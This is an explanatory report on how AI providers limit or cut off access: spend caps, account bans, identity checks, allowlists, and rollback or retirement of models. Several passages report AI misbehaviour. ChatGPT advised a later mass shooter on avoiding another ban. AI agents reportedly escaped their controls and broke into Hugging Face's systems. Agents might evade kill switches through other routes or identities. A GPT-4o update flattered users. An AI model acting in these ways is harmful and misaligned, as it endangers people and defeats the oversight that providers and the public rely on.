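Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, instead used a cap to phase out open-ended chats for users under 18. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would limit them to two hours of these chats a day, gradually reduce this allowance, and end the chats by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. The company gave questions from regulators as one of its reasons for the change. Based on figures in SiliconANGLE (2025), about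 10% of its 20 million users were minors.

Character.AI's limit of two hours a day for minors was generous. AI for Education's *Character.AI Bans Minors from Using Companion Bots* cites research that the service's users averaged about two hours a day, so a typical user might hardly have noticed the limit. It could help a teenager who was spending whole evenings with a chatbot, but it would not prevent a character from encouraging self-harm in the first ten minutes. The company never presented the limit as a lasting solution, and replaced it with a ban in less than four weeks.

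Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that under-18s have had no open-ended chats on Character.AI since 25 November. Both the cap and the ban required the company to know who was under 18, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how it would verify ages. The law firm CMS writes that several smaller developers set up services to attract these teenagers, and that such services are generally far less safe.

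### Purpose and payment

A spend cap applies regardless of what a customer is doing. Suppose a hospital on the Start tier uses Fable 5.2 to summarise 600 patient records a day, at 1,000 output tokens each. Counting output alone, it spends $24 a day and reaches its cap on the 21st of the month. The fraudster reaches the same cap on the first morning and gets the same error message. The cap may well do more damage to the hospital, which goes without summaries for over a week, than to the fraudster, who already has 62,500 emails and may need no more.

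The hospital and the fraudster can both ask for a higher cap, but the fraudster will reach the 50% use that Anthropic requires sooner. Whether the request process protects anyone depends on how carefully Anthropic checks who is asking.

Until recently, customers could raise their spending cap by buying credits. Chiba (2025), in *I've summarized the concept of Claude API rate limits and spend limits*, described a system of this kind at Anthropic in December 2025, when the top cap was $5,000. A mid-2026 version of Anthropic's rules put an organisation on the top standard tier, with a $200,000 cap, as soon as its credit purchases totalled $400. Anthropic also noted that customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud had rate limits but no spend limits. It has since stopped raising tiers in return for deposits, which makes its caps somewhat better protection against a fraudster with money.

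Subscribers can still pay for more usage. At $100 a month, Anthropic's Max plan offers five times the usage of the cheaper Pro plan (*What is the Max plan?*). Subscribers to either plan can buy credits to continue past their limits, and some ChatGPT subscribers can buy an instant reset of both their five-hour and weekly limits. OpenAI limits voice conversations with GPT-Live-1 to 3 hours a day on Plus and 15 hours on the $100 Pro plan, and sets no limit on the $200 plan. These terms make sense if the limits are meant to recover the cost of computing, but not if they are meant to protect users from long conversations, because paying an extra $100 removes the voice limit.

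Caps also apply to each customer separately, so they do not limit a model's total use. A thousand Start customers can together spend just under $500,000 a month without any of them reaching a cap. Every account that reached its cap starts working again on the first of the month. That includes the fraudster's account, unless someone at Anthropic has noticed what he was doing and closed it.

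## Suspending or terminating an account

*Suspension* ends a customer's access temporarily, and *termination* ends it permanently. Providers often call either one a ban. Rate limits and spending caps apply automatically to every customer, but a provider bans a particular customer only after deciding that they have broken the rules or pose a danger.

### From a signal to a ban

The process starts with a signal that something may be wrong. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two sources, the company's own detection systems and reports from users. *Hash matching* is probably the most reliable kind of detection. Software computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded image and compares it with those of known child abuse images. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of the year, and 12,614 of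 them came from hash matching (Anthropic, 2026).

Text is harder to judge, because a novelist and someone planning an attack may type the same words. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that software flags suspicious accounts and conversations, and trained staff then review the flagged passage, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a closer look.

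Human review is necessary because dangerous users are so rare that even an accurate detector can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A detector that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else will flag 900 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. If the company banned everyone flagged, fewer than one in a hundred of the banned users would be dangerous.

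When staff find a violation, they can choose a milder response than a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists warnings and limits on access as well as termination, and says the choice depends partly on the severity of the violation and whether the user has a history of them. A warning leaves the user's access intact, though further violations may lead to permanent closure of the account. When a violation merits a ban, OpenAI can skip the milder steps and aims to revoke access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

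Some suspensions protect the customer. If a thief seems to have taken over an account, OpenAI may suspend it temporarily.

### Grounds and appeals

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users in most of the world, give the company three main grounds for banning a user: the user broke its rules, the law requires the ban, or the use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. The third ground is very broad because it requires neither a broken rule nor actual harm. OpenAI can also suspend access over an unpaid bill. These terms would probably give OpenAI the right to cut off a user in almost any emergency.

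OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* use nearly the same grounds but give users some added protection. OpenAI must act "reasonably and objectively" and make reasonable efforts to warn users before terminating their accounts, so they can save their data. It can skip the warning if, for example, it reasonably believes that continued access would cause damage. European users can take disputes to their local courts. The terms for other countries send most disputes to private arbitration and promise advance notice only to people whose accounts have been inactive for a year. Businesses that use the API have separate terms.

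Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its usage policy, breaches of its terms of service or being opened from an unsupported location, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. To appeal, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. People on personal plans can also log in after a ban to download their data. OpenAI handles appeals through its support team.

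A user banned by Google could lose much more than access to AI. Google's terms of service let it delete a user's whole Google Account for a serious or repeated breach, and for many people that account includes their email and stored files.

### What to cut off

Closing an account often shuts down more than the problem requires. If one of fifty agents on an account goes wrong, the customer would rather lose that agent than all fifty.

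| Target | Who can block it | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| One request | The provider, or the customer before passing it on | The next request |
| One session | The customer, if it runs its own gateway | The agent's other sessions |
| One agent | The customer, if it runs its own gateway | The customer's other agents |
| One API key | The provider or the customer | Software that uses other keys |
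| One end user | The customer, or the provider if it receives safety identifiers | The product, for everyone else |
| One employee's account | The provider or the employer's administrator | Colleagues' accounts |
| A whole organisation | The provider, or the customer in an emergency | Nothing for that customer |

A narrow block disrupts less legitimate use, but whoever imposes it must be able to identify the target. If fifty agents share one API key, the provider may not know which one sent a request, and the customer can find out more easily. Employers already have a similar power over staff, since OpenAI's *Service Terms* let a company's administrators suspend people from its ChatGPT workspace.

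MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a tool called Agent Kill Switch that lets customers block individual agents. As MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains, the customer sends its agents' requests through a *model proxy*, a relay between the agents and the model. Each agent has its own registered identity, which it proves with a signed digital token. Detection software at the proxy checks for problems, such as leaks of personal data, and flags the agent responsible. An employee then reviews what the agent did and either clears the flags or quarantines the agent. The proxy refuses all requests from a quarantined agent. The employee can reverse a mistake in seconds, and a log records who made each decision.

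MuleSoft points out that the alternative is to redeploy the whole system the agent runs on, which is slow. Axios reports in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that an operator can also halt a single request, a session or, in an emergency, an entire company account.

Axios quotes the company as promising that the kill order "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it", but that depends on the customer's setup. The block works only at proxies where the customer has installed it, and only if the agent's identity exactly matches a blocked one. An agent that could reach a model by another route, or under another identity, would get through. The detection software detects nothing unless the customer also chooses rules for it.

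MuleSoft's tool can flag an agent but never quarantines one automatically, so an agent flagged at midnight keeps running until an employee looks at the flag. Axios reports that after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI began requiring its staff to pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. MuleSoft's approach keeps false alarms from interrupting useful work, which matters if they are common, but OpenAI's makes more sense when a half-day delay could be disastrous.

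### Many accounts, one operator

Someone whose account is closed can often open another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of exploiting this on a large scale. It said they had used Claude for *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but these campaigns broke Anthropic's terms and its ban on commercial access from China.

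Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, an average of about 690 exchanges per account.

Per-account limits would hardly restrict this. Anthropic now allows 4,000 requests a minute on its Start tier, so one account could send about 670 requests in ten seconds. If each answer ran to 2,000 tokens, the output would cost about $54 at the current price of Fable 5.2, roughly a tenth of the tier's monthly spending cap. Some accounts must have been much busier than the average. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, and if it had only 200, each made about 17,000 exchanges on average. The rate limit would allow that many in under five minutes, but at 2,000 tokens an answer they would cost about $1,360, well over the monthly cap.

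Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching patterns of requests at coordinated times, and request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. These are Anthropic's own claims about its competitors, though it says other companies had seen some of the same activity.

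Banning the accounts did not end the campaigns. The three companies bought access from resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, which made it harder to spot.

If Anthropic took 20 days on average to catch each of those 20,000 accounts, the reseller would have to open 1,000 new ones a day to stay the same size. If Anthropic cut the average to two days, the reseller would need 10,000 a day. Faster bans raise the cost of evasion in proportion, but they do not reduce the copying until the reseller can no longer afford the replacements. Each ban limits only the harm done through that account, and the reseller can use each new account until it is caught too.

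### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

A single determined person can also get around a ban. On 10 February 2026, eight months after OpenAI banned her ChatGPT account, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the ban in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account, staff reviewed it, and OpenAI closed it for violating the usage policy. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that the attacker logged in to a second account soon after the ban and used it until the day of the attack, still often to talk about violence. ChatGPT also gave her advice on avoiding another ban. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who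 come back, but O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public.

The ban seems to have caused only a short interruption. It may also have made the danger harder to see, because anyone reviewing the second account would have lacked the history of the first. OpenAI might have been able to connect the two. British Columbia, which is suing the company, says OpenAI held the user's name, email and internet addresses for both accounts (Tom's Hardware, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, 2026).

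The fiercest dispute is over OpenAI's decision not to tell the police. O'Leary wrote that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Victims, families and school staff have filed more than three dozen lawsuits in the United States. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) describes their central claim, that an internal safety team recommended going to the police and company leaders overruled it. The plaintiffs attribute the decision to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and rejected the charge that those responsible do not prioritise safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has publicly apologised for failing to report the account.

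A referral matters because the police can act on a person, whereas a ban affects only an account. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented this attack. A lower threshold would also send the police more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. With 900 planners among 100,000 flagged users, there could be many such reports unless the human reviewers are very accurate.

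OpenAI has nevertheless lowered its threshold for referrals. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider one, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. OpenAI had made some of these changes several months before she wrote. She also promised better detection of returning users and regular checks on the automated systems' thresholds. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI had set up a direct point of contact with the Canadian federal police by late April.

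Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the new system works better. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its dealings with the attacker, and in September ordered the company to produce it. OpenAI is challenging that order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province's lawsuit also demands the chat logs. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) reports that in November the departing attorney general called on the incoming government to continue the suit.

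OpenAI had the technical ability to cut off access, and it closed the first account once it had decided to. A better shutdown mechanism would not have helped it recognise the second account.

### Identity checks

A provider that knew who its customers were could come closer to banning a person rather than just an account. Anthropic has begun to ask some users for proof of identity. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), which reproduces two versions of Anthropic's help page, shows that the checks cover "a few use cases" and that users may face one when they try to use certain capabilities. Anthropic says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. After the copying campaigns, it also tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because people had most often exploited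 those routes to set up fraudulent accounts.

Such checks would probably work better against a lone teenager than against a reseller. A teenager has at most a passport and a driving licence, and would have to borrow someone else's documents to return after a ban. A reseller can pay people to register under their real names, or pass the check once and share the account among many buyers.

The checks also have drawbacks for honest users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and an identity check ties those conversations to a legal name that a thief or a government might obtain. Some people have no valid documents, and others, such as dissidents or people hiding from a violent partner, may have good reasons not to show theirs. Anthropic limits these drawbacks by checking only some uses, but this means that someone who only chats may never be checked.

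A provider could instead make better use of the information it already has, as British Columbia's complaint implies OpenAI should have done. This would spare most users from handing over documents. It would also produce mistakes, because a family or school may share one internet address, and a provider that relied on the address alone could ban a pupil for something a classmate did.

### Ban counts and mistaken bans

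Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. *Public Data. Public Sources*, a collection of official disclosures on the campaign website No AI Lockout, reproduces the 1.45 million figure from Anthropic's reporting. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts (Anthropic, 2025).

These totals count accounts, so they are a poor measure of how many people Anthropic has stopped. A reseller who replaced 1,000 banned accounts a day would add about 180,000 bans in half a year and still be in business. The totals also combine people who signed up from the wrong country with people who were planning crimes, and they leave out how long each account was active before the ban. OpenAI's ban on the Tumbler Ridge attacker would count as a success by this measure.

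Appeals give some idea of how often Anthropic bans the wrong customer. In the second half of 2024, Anthropic received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, about 4.2% (Anthropic, 2025). In the second half of 2025, it received 52,000 and overturned 1,700, about 3.3%. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 and overturned 42,000, or 10.6%. The jump in 2026 may mean that Anthropic became more careless about whom it banned, or that it became more willing to admit mistakes.

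The true number of mistaken bans in early 2026 is probably higher than 42,000, because some innocent users will not have appealed. It is probably far lower than the roughly 1.2 million you would get by applying the 10.6% rate to all 11.4 million banned accounts, because someone running thousands of fraudulent accounts has less reason to appeal than an innocent customer does.

Well-documented individual cases are harder to find. The blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* mentions recent reports of an entire company losing access to Claude, but Anthropic's own count of overturned bans is much stronger evidence that some bans are mistaken.

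If Anthropic wrongly closed the homework app's account, every pupil would lose the service until Anthropic resolved the appeal, and it promises only to reply as soon as it can. Individual users have little prospect of compensation. Where the law allows, OpenAI's terms outside Europe limit its liability to $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A subscriber to the $100-a-month Pro plan could recover at most $1,200, however much work they lost.

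## Cutting off a class of customers

Besides banning accounts for something the customer did, a provider may refuse a whole group, such as companies in a certain country, competitors, or everyone who has not passed a check, because of who they are. A customer in the group can lose access, or never get it, without breaking any rule.

Refusing customers in advance matters most when a single answer is enough to enable harm, because the provider does not have to recognise the dangerous question.

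### Blocklists and allowlists

A provider can refuse the customers on a *blocklist* and serve everyone else, or serve only the customers on an *allowlist*. Either list can name particular organisations or describe a class, such as companies with headquarters in China. A blocklist tends to let in dangerous customers whom the provider has failed to identify, while an allowlist tends to shut out harmless ones whom the provider has not checked.

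Suppose 100,000 organisations want a model that is good at hacking, and 100 of them would misuse it. A blocklist that names 80 of the 100 lets in the other 20 attackers and all 99,900 honest organisations. An allowlist of 200 organisations shuts out at least 99,700 honest ones, but even if the provider chose the 200 at random, it could expect to admit only 0.2 attackers. A short allowlist is therefore safe largely because it admits so few organisations. A random allowlist of 20,000 would admit about 20 attackers, as many as the blocklist does, and still exclude about 80,000 honest organisations. Attackers would probably also be more eager to apply than most organisations, so careless vetting would admit more of them than a random draw.

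### Countries and owners

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic tightened terms that already excluded customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from excluded countries were still using Claude, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The new rule bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an excluded country, wherever it operates. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

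Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if its staff object. Such a company might also use Claude in products for the military or train a competing model on Claude's answers. The rule took effect immediately and was the first of its kind from a major US AI company, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions.

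Anthropic's announcement does not explain how to apply the 50% threshold to indirect ownership. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a Dutch software firm. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese company 36% of the Dutch firm, which is below the threshold. But the Chinese company can outvote the holding company's other shareholders, and the holding company can outvote the Dutch firm's. The rule probably covers the Dutch firm anyway, because it is based on control, and the 50% figure is only one way of showing control. A Chinese investor with 45% of a company whose other shareholders are all small might also control it, and Anthropic would have to make a judgement.

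The Dutch firm would lose access even if it made nothing more sensitive than accounting software, because the rule depends on what its owner could be forced to do. But a company that lies about its owners, or buys access from a reseller as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did, can get around the rule until Anthropic finds out.

### Competitors

Windsurf makes a programming tool that lets users choose between models from several providers. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to the *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), credited to Cognition, which later took over Windsurf. Windsurf could buy some capacity from other companies that host Claude, but not enough at such short notice. It ended direct access to the three models for free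 and trial users, warned everyone else of possible shortages, and offered a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Anthropic acted mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (quoted in The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, though Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for what it used.

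Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still independent at the time. OpenAI's takeover then collapsed at the last moment, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. By 16 July Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had cut Windsurf off as part of a group it never joined. That may have been a sensible business precaution, but it shows that a restriction based on who a customer is can rest on a guess.

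Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude on 29 July 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model*. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, and it said OpenAI's engineers had broken them by using Claude Code before the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI said it had used its access for safety work and benchmarking (comparing models on standard tests). Anthropic made an exception for both purposes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. The case is partly an ordinary ban, since Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking a rule, but competitors are far more likely than other customers to break that rule.

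OpenAI gave much longer notice when it decided to stop supplying Cursor, another programming tool. Elon Musk's company SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end access on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest its contract provided for. It withheld future models from Cursor in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* praises Cursor's team and bases the decision on the new owner, saying that Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

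The cut-off never happened. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access on the day of the deadline, and the companies reached a new agreement on 2 December. Mint's *OpenAI reverses Grok Build (formerly Cursor) access cutoff plan* describes stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but neither company has released many details. The long notice gave the companies time to negotiate and developers time to prepare. Giving a dangerous customer 76 days' notice would be a poor choice, because the customer could keep using the models during that time.

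*AI Neutrality* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, warns that a dominant provider has a "kill switch" over customers that become its competitors. The provider could also slow their service, which would be harder to detect. This concern applies to Windsurf, whose product competed with Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic cut Windsurf off within a week of telling it, and needed no new technology or government order to do so. A provider may cut customers off too readily when its business interests favour it.

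### Vetted customers

An allowlist is more common for models that a provider considers too dangerous to sell to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic intended the programme, Project Glasswing, to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. It chose organisations whose software matters to many people, and estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

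Mythos 5 followed on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 shares an underlying model with Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public the same day with stronger safeguards. An allowlist's usual mistake is to exclude honest companies. That does much less harm here because those companies can still use Fable 5 for most work, although its safeguards block much of what a security team might want.

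By late November Anthropic was selling a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to organisations that had passed its verification programmes for cybersecurity or life sciences. It starts at the same price as Fable 5.2, so approved customers pay nothing extra for the weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety, although some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing exemption for now. Monitoring is still useful after vetting because an employee of an approved company may misuse the model, or a thief may steal the company's API key.

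The list will be harder to manage as it grows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced security tools, at least a thousand times the number of first partners, which was 200. Anthropic could examine 200 organisations closely, but 200,000 would need a quicker process, and the list would no longer be short enough to make up for mistakes.

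Governments can also influence who is on a list. A US order in June 2026 interrupted access to Mythos 5. On 26 June, the government allowed access to resume for a set of American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The set included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). Foreign Glasswing partners still had to wait, even though they had met Anthropic's own requirements.

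On the same day, OpenAI began selling GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners, about 20 according to Quartz (2026). Two White House offices had asked it to limit the release while the administration worked out how to test the security of new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

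Accounts differ on who chose the partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only gave the government their names. But in a staff memo that Quartz cites, Altman said the government was approving access customer by customer. If he was right, officials had more control over the list than OpenAI's public statement suggests.

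OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July, after 13 days, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Government experts had tested it further in the meantime. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance and said that companies alone decide when to release their models, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. OpenAI had complied with the request because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release, but it objected to making such lists normal practice. It argued that they keep the best tools from people who need them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

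The short list delayed those people but did not break anyone's product, because no customer yet depended on GPT-5.6. Fable 5's customers, however, had three days to start building on the model before they lost it. If a provider is unsure about a new model, starting with a short list and gradually expanding it is much less disruptive than releasing the model fully and then withdrawing it.

### What the provider has to know

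A provider can apply these restrictions only if it can tell which customers belong to the group. In ordinary business, it sees the internet address behind each direct request and usually the billing details of the account. It has to collect any other information it needs.

| Ground for the restriction | Where the information comes from | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Internet address, phone number, billing address | A virtual private network (VPN) hides the address; a reseller can pay from another country |
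| Ownership | Company registers, the customer's own declaration | Holding companies hide the real owner; some registers do not name owners |
| Nationality | A passport or similar document | Most customers have never shown one |
| Being a competitor | Contracts, company announcements, news reports | A takeover may fail; staff may use another company's account |
| Professional role | An application, outside references, a security review | A genuine professional may misuse the model or lose control of the account |

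A customer's location is the easiest attribute to collect and probably the easiest to fake. Ownership is harder to fake and harder to check, and it can change suddenly when someone buys the company. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

Vetting produces better information mainly because the customer has to provide it. A company excluded by a blocklist can stay quiet and hope the provider never investigates, but under an allowlist it has no access until it satisfies the provider, which can keep asking questions. This process suits a few hundred organisations that badly want a special model, but it would be a heavy burden on millions of people who want help with an email.

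### Customers with users of their own

A provider may know its customers well but know nothing about the people who use their products. If a Chinese company bought 51% of the homework app, Anthropic's ownership rule would cut off Claude for the app and all its pupils, wherever they live. If the app were instead wholly American-owned but one of its users worked for an excluded company, that user's requests would arrive under the app's API key, and Anthropic might not know who sent them.

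Anthropic ran into this problem with xAI, Musk's AI company, whose staff were using Claude through Cursor. In January 2026, they found that Claude no longer responded to them there. Tony Wu, an xAI co-founder, told staff that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy towards "all its major competitors", according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. Cursor was still independent of Musk then. Anthropic probably needed Cursor's help to cut off xAI without affecting Cursor's other customers, since Cursor knew which of its users worked for xAI.

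A provider can also leave it to its customers to identify which users must be cut off. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals and whether any could reach the two models indirectly (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). An employee might do so through an internal tool or an agent that sends requests automatically, without knowing which model it uses. Each company is well placed to check its own staff and users, but the restriction works only if every company between the provider and the user does so.

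An allowlist has the same gap. OpenAI's 20 partners were organisations, and if each had given 5,000 employees access to GPT-5.6, 100,000 people could have used it. OpenAI would then have depended on its partners to identify and supervise those users.

Cutting off an intermediary also does not always cut off its users. Windsurf's free users could still reach Claude by entering their own API key. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, Cursor's users would have been able to do the same with OpenAI's models, or to reach them through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Users who bring their own key become the provider's direct customers, with accounts it can limit or close. This helps if the provider is worried about misuse by people it cannot identify, but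 defeats the purpose if it wanted those people to have no access at all.

Anthropic has since tried to make users' identities matter less. In August 2026 it began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the model runs in the background on a fixed task and the user receives only the result, such as a suggested fix for a flaw, so the user cannot ask it to write an attack. This should rule out many kinds of misuse by people Anthropic has not vetted.

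But a repair also shows where the flaw is, so an attacker who submits someone else's code could exploit the flaw before the owner fixes it. Anthropic's own scanning product, Claude Security, is for code that the customer owns, but much important software is open source, so anyone can copy and submit it. Anthropic and its partners have measures to keep the model to its assigned task, but the announcement does not explain how they check that the submitter owns the code.

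## Withdrawing a model or closing a service

Every control described so far leaves the model running for at least some users. If the fault is in the model itself, as with Harrow's wrong doses, the provider has to change or remove the model for everyone.

A provider can remove all or part of its service in five ways. *Disabling a feature* removes one function, such as image editing, and leaves the rest of the model in use. A *rollback* replaces the model with an earlier version. *Retirement* ends access to a model on an announced date. *Withdrawal* ends access to a model immediately, while the provider's other models stay available. *Closing the service* ends access to everything the provider offers.

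| Act | New requests | Agents in the middle of a task | Stored data | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a feature | The model answers without the feature | Continue until a step needs the feature | Stays | In use |
| Rollback | Go to the earlier version | Continue on the earlier version | Stays, including what the faulty version wrote | Old version in use, new one in storage |
| Retirement | Fail after the date, or go to a newer model | Their owners have time to finish or move them | Stays; old chats may continue with a newer model | In storage, or still serving some customers |
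| Withdrawal | Fail, or go to another model if one is ready | Fail at the next request unless another model takes over | Stays | In storage |
| Closing the service | Fail | Fail at the next request | The provider has to return, keep or delete it | In storage, unless the provider sells or deletes them |

A rollback disrupts agents less than a withdrawal does, but it adds a risk, because an agent continues a half-finished task with a different model from the one that started it. Neither reverses what a model has already done. If Harrow rolled back its model today, yesterday's wrong doses would still be in the patients' records.

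A withdrawn model still exists, because its weights are files that stay in storage until someone deletes them. The provider's staff can keep using the model internally, and someone could still steal it. The provider can restore it by loading the files onto its servers again, as Anthropic did after a government order led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Even the provider's bankruptcy might not lead to the model's deletion, because the weights are valuable property that another company could buy.

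### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's rollback of its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows how long each step can take. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a provider places ahead of each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version.

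The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

The update was therefore fully live for about four days. OpenAI spent roughly two of them finding the problem and one restoring the old version, so even an instant rollback would have shortened the episode by only about a quarter. Holding back the release would have avoided all four days. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter and agree too much, its other test results looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI released it and later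 admitted that this was a mistake.

A rollback also requires an earlier version without the problem. OpenAI had one, which it had been using until that Thursday. If every recent version of a model shares a danger, such as skill at writing attack software, the provider might have to go back so far that customers would consider the rollback a withdrawal.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI found it much harder to retire GPT-4o than to roll it back. It first removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers protested, and OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

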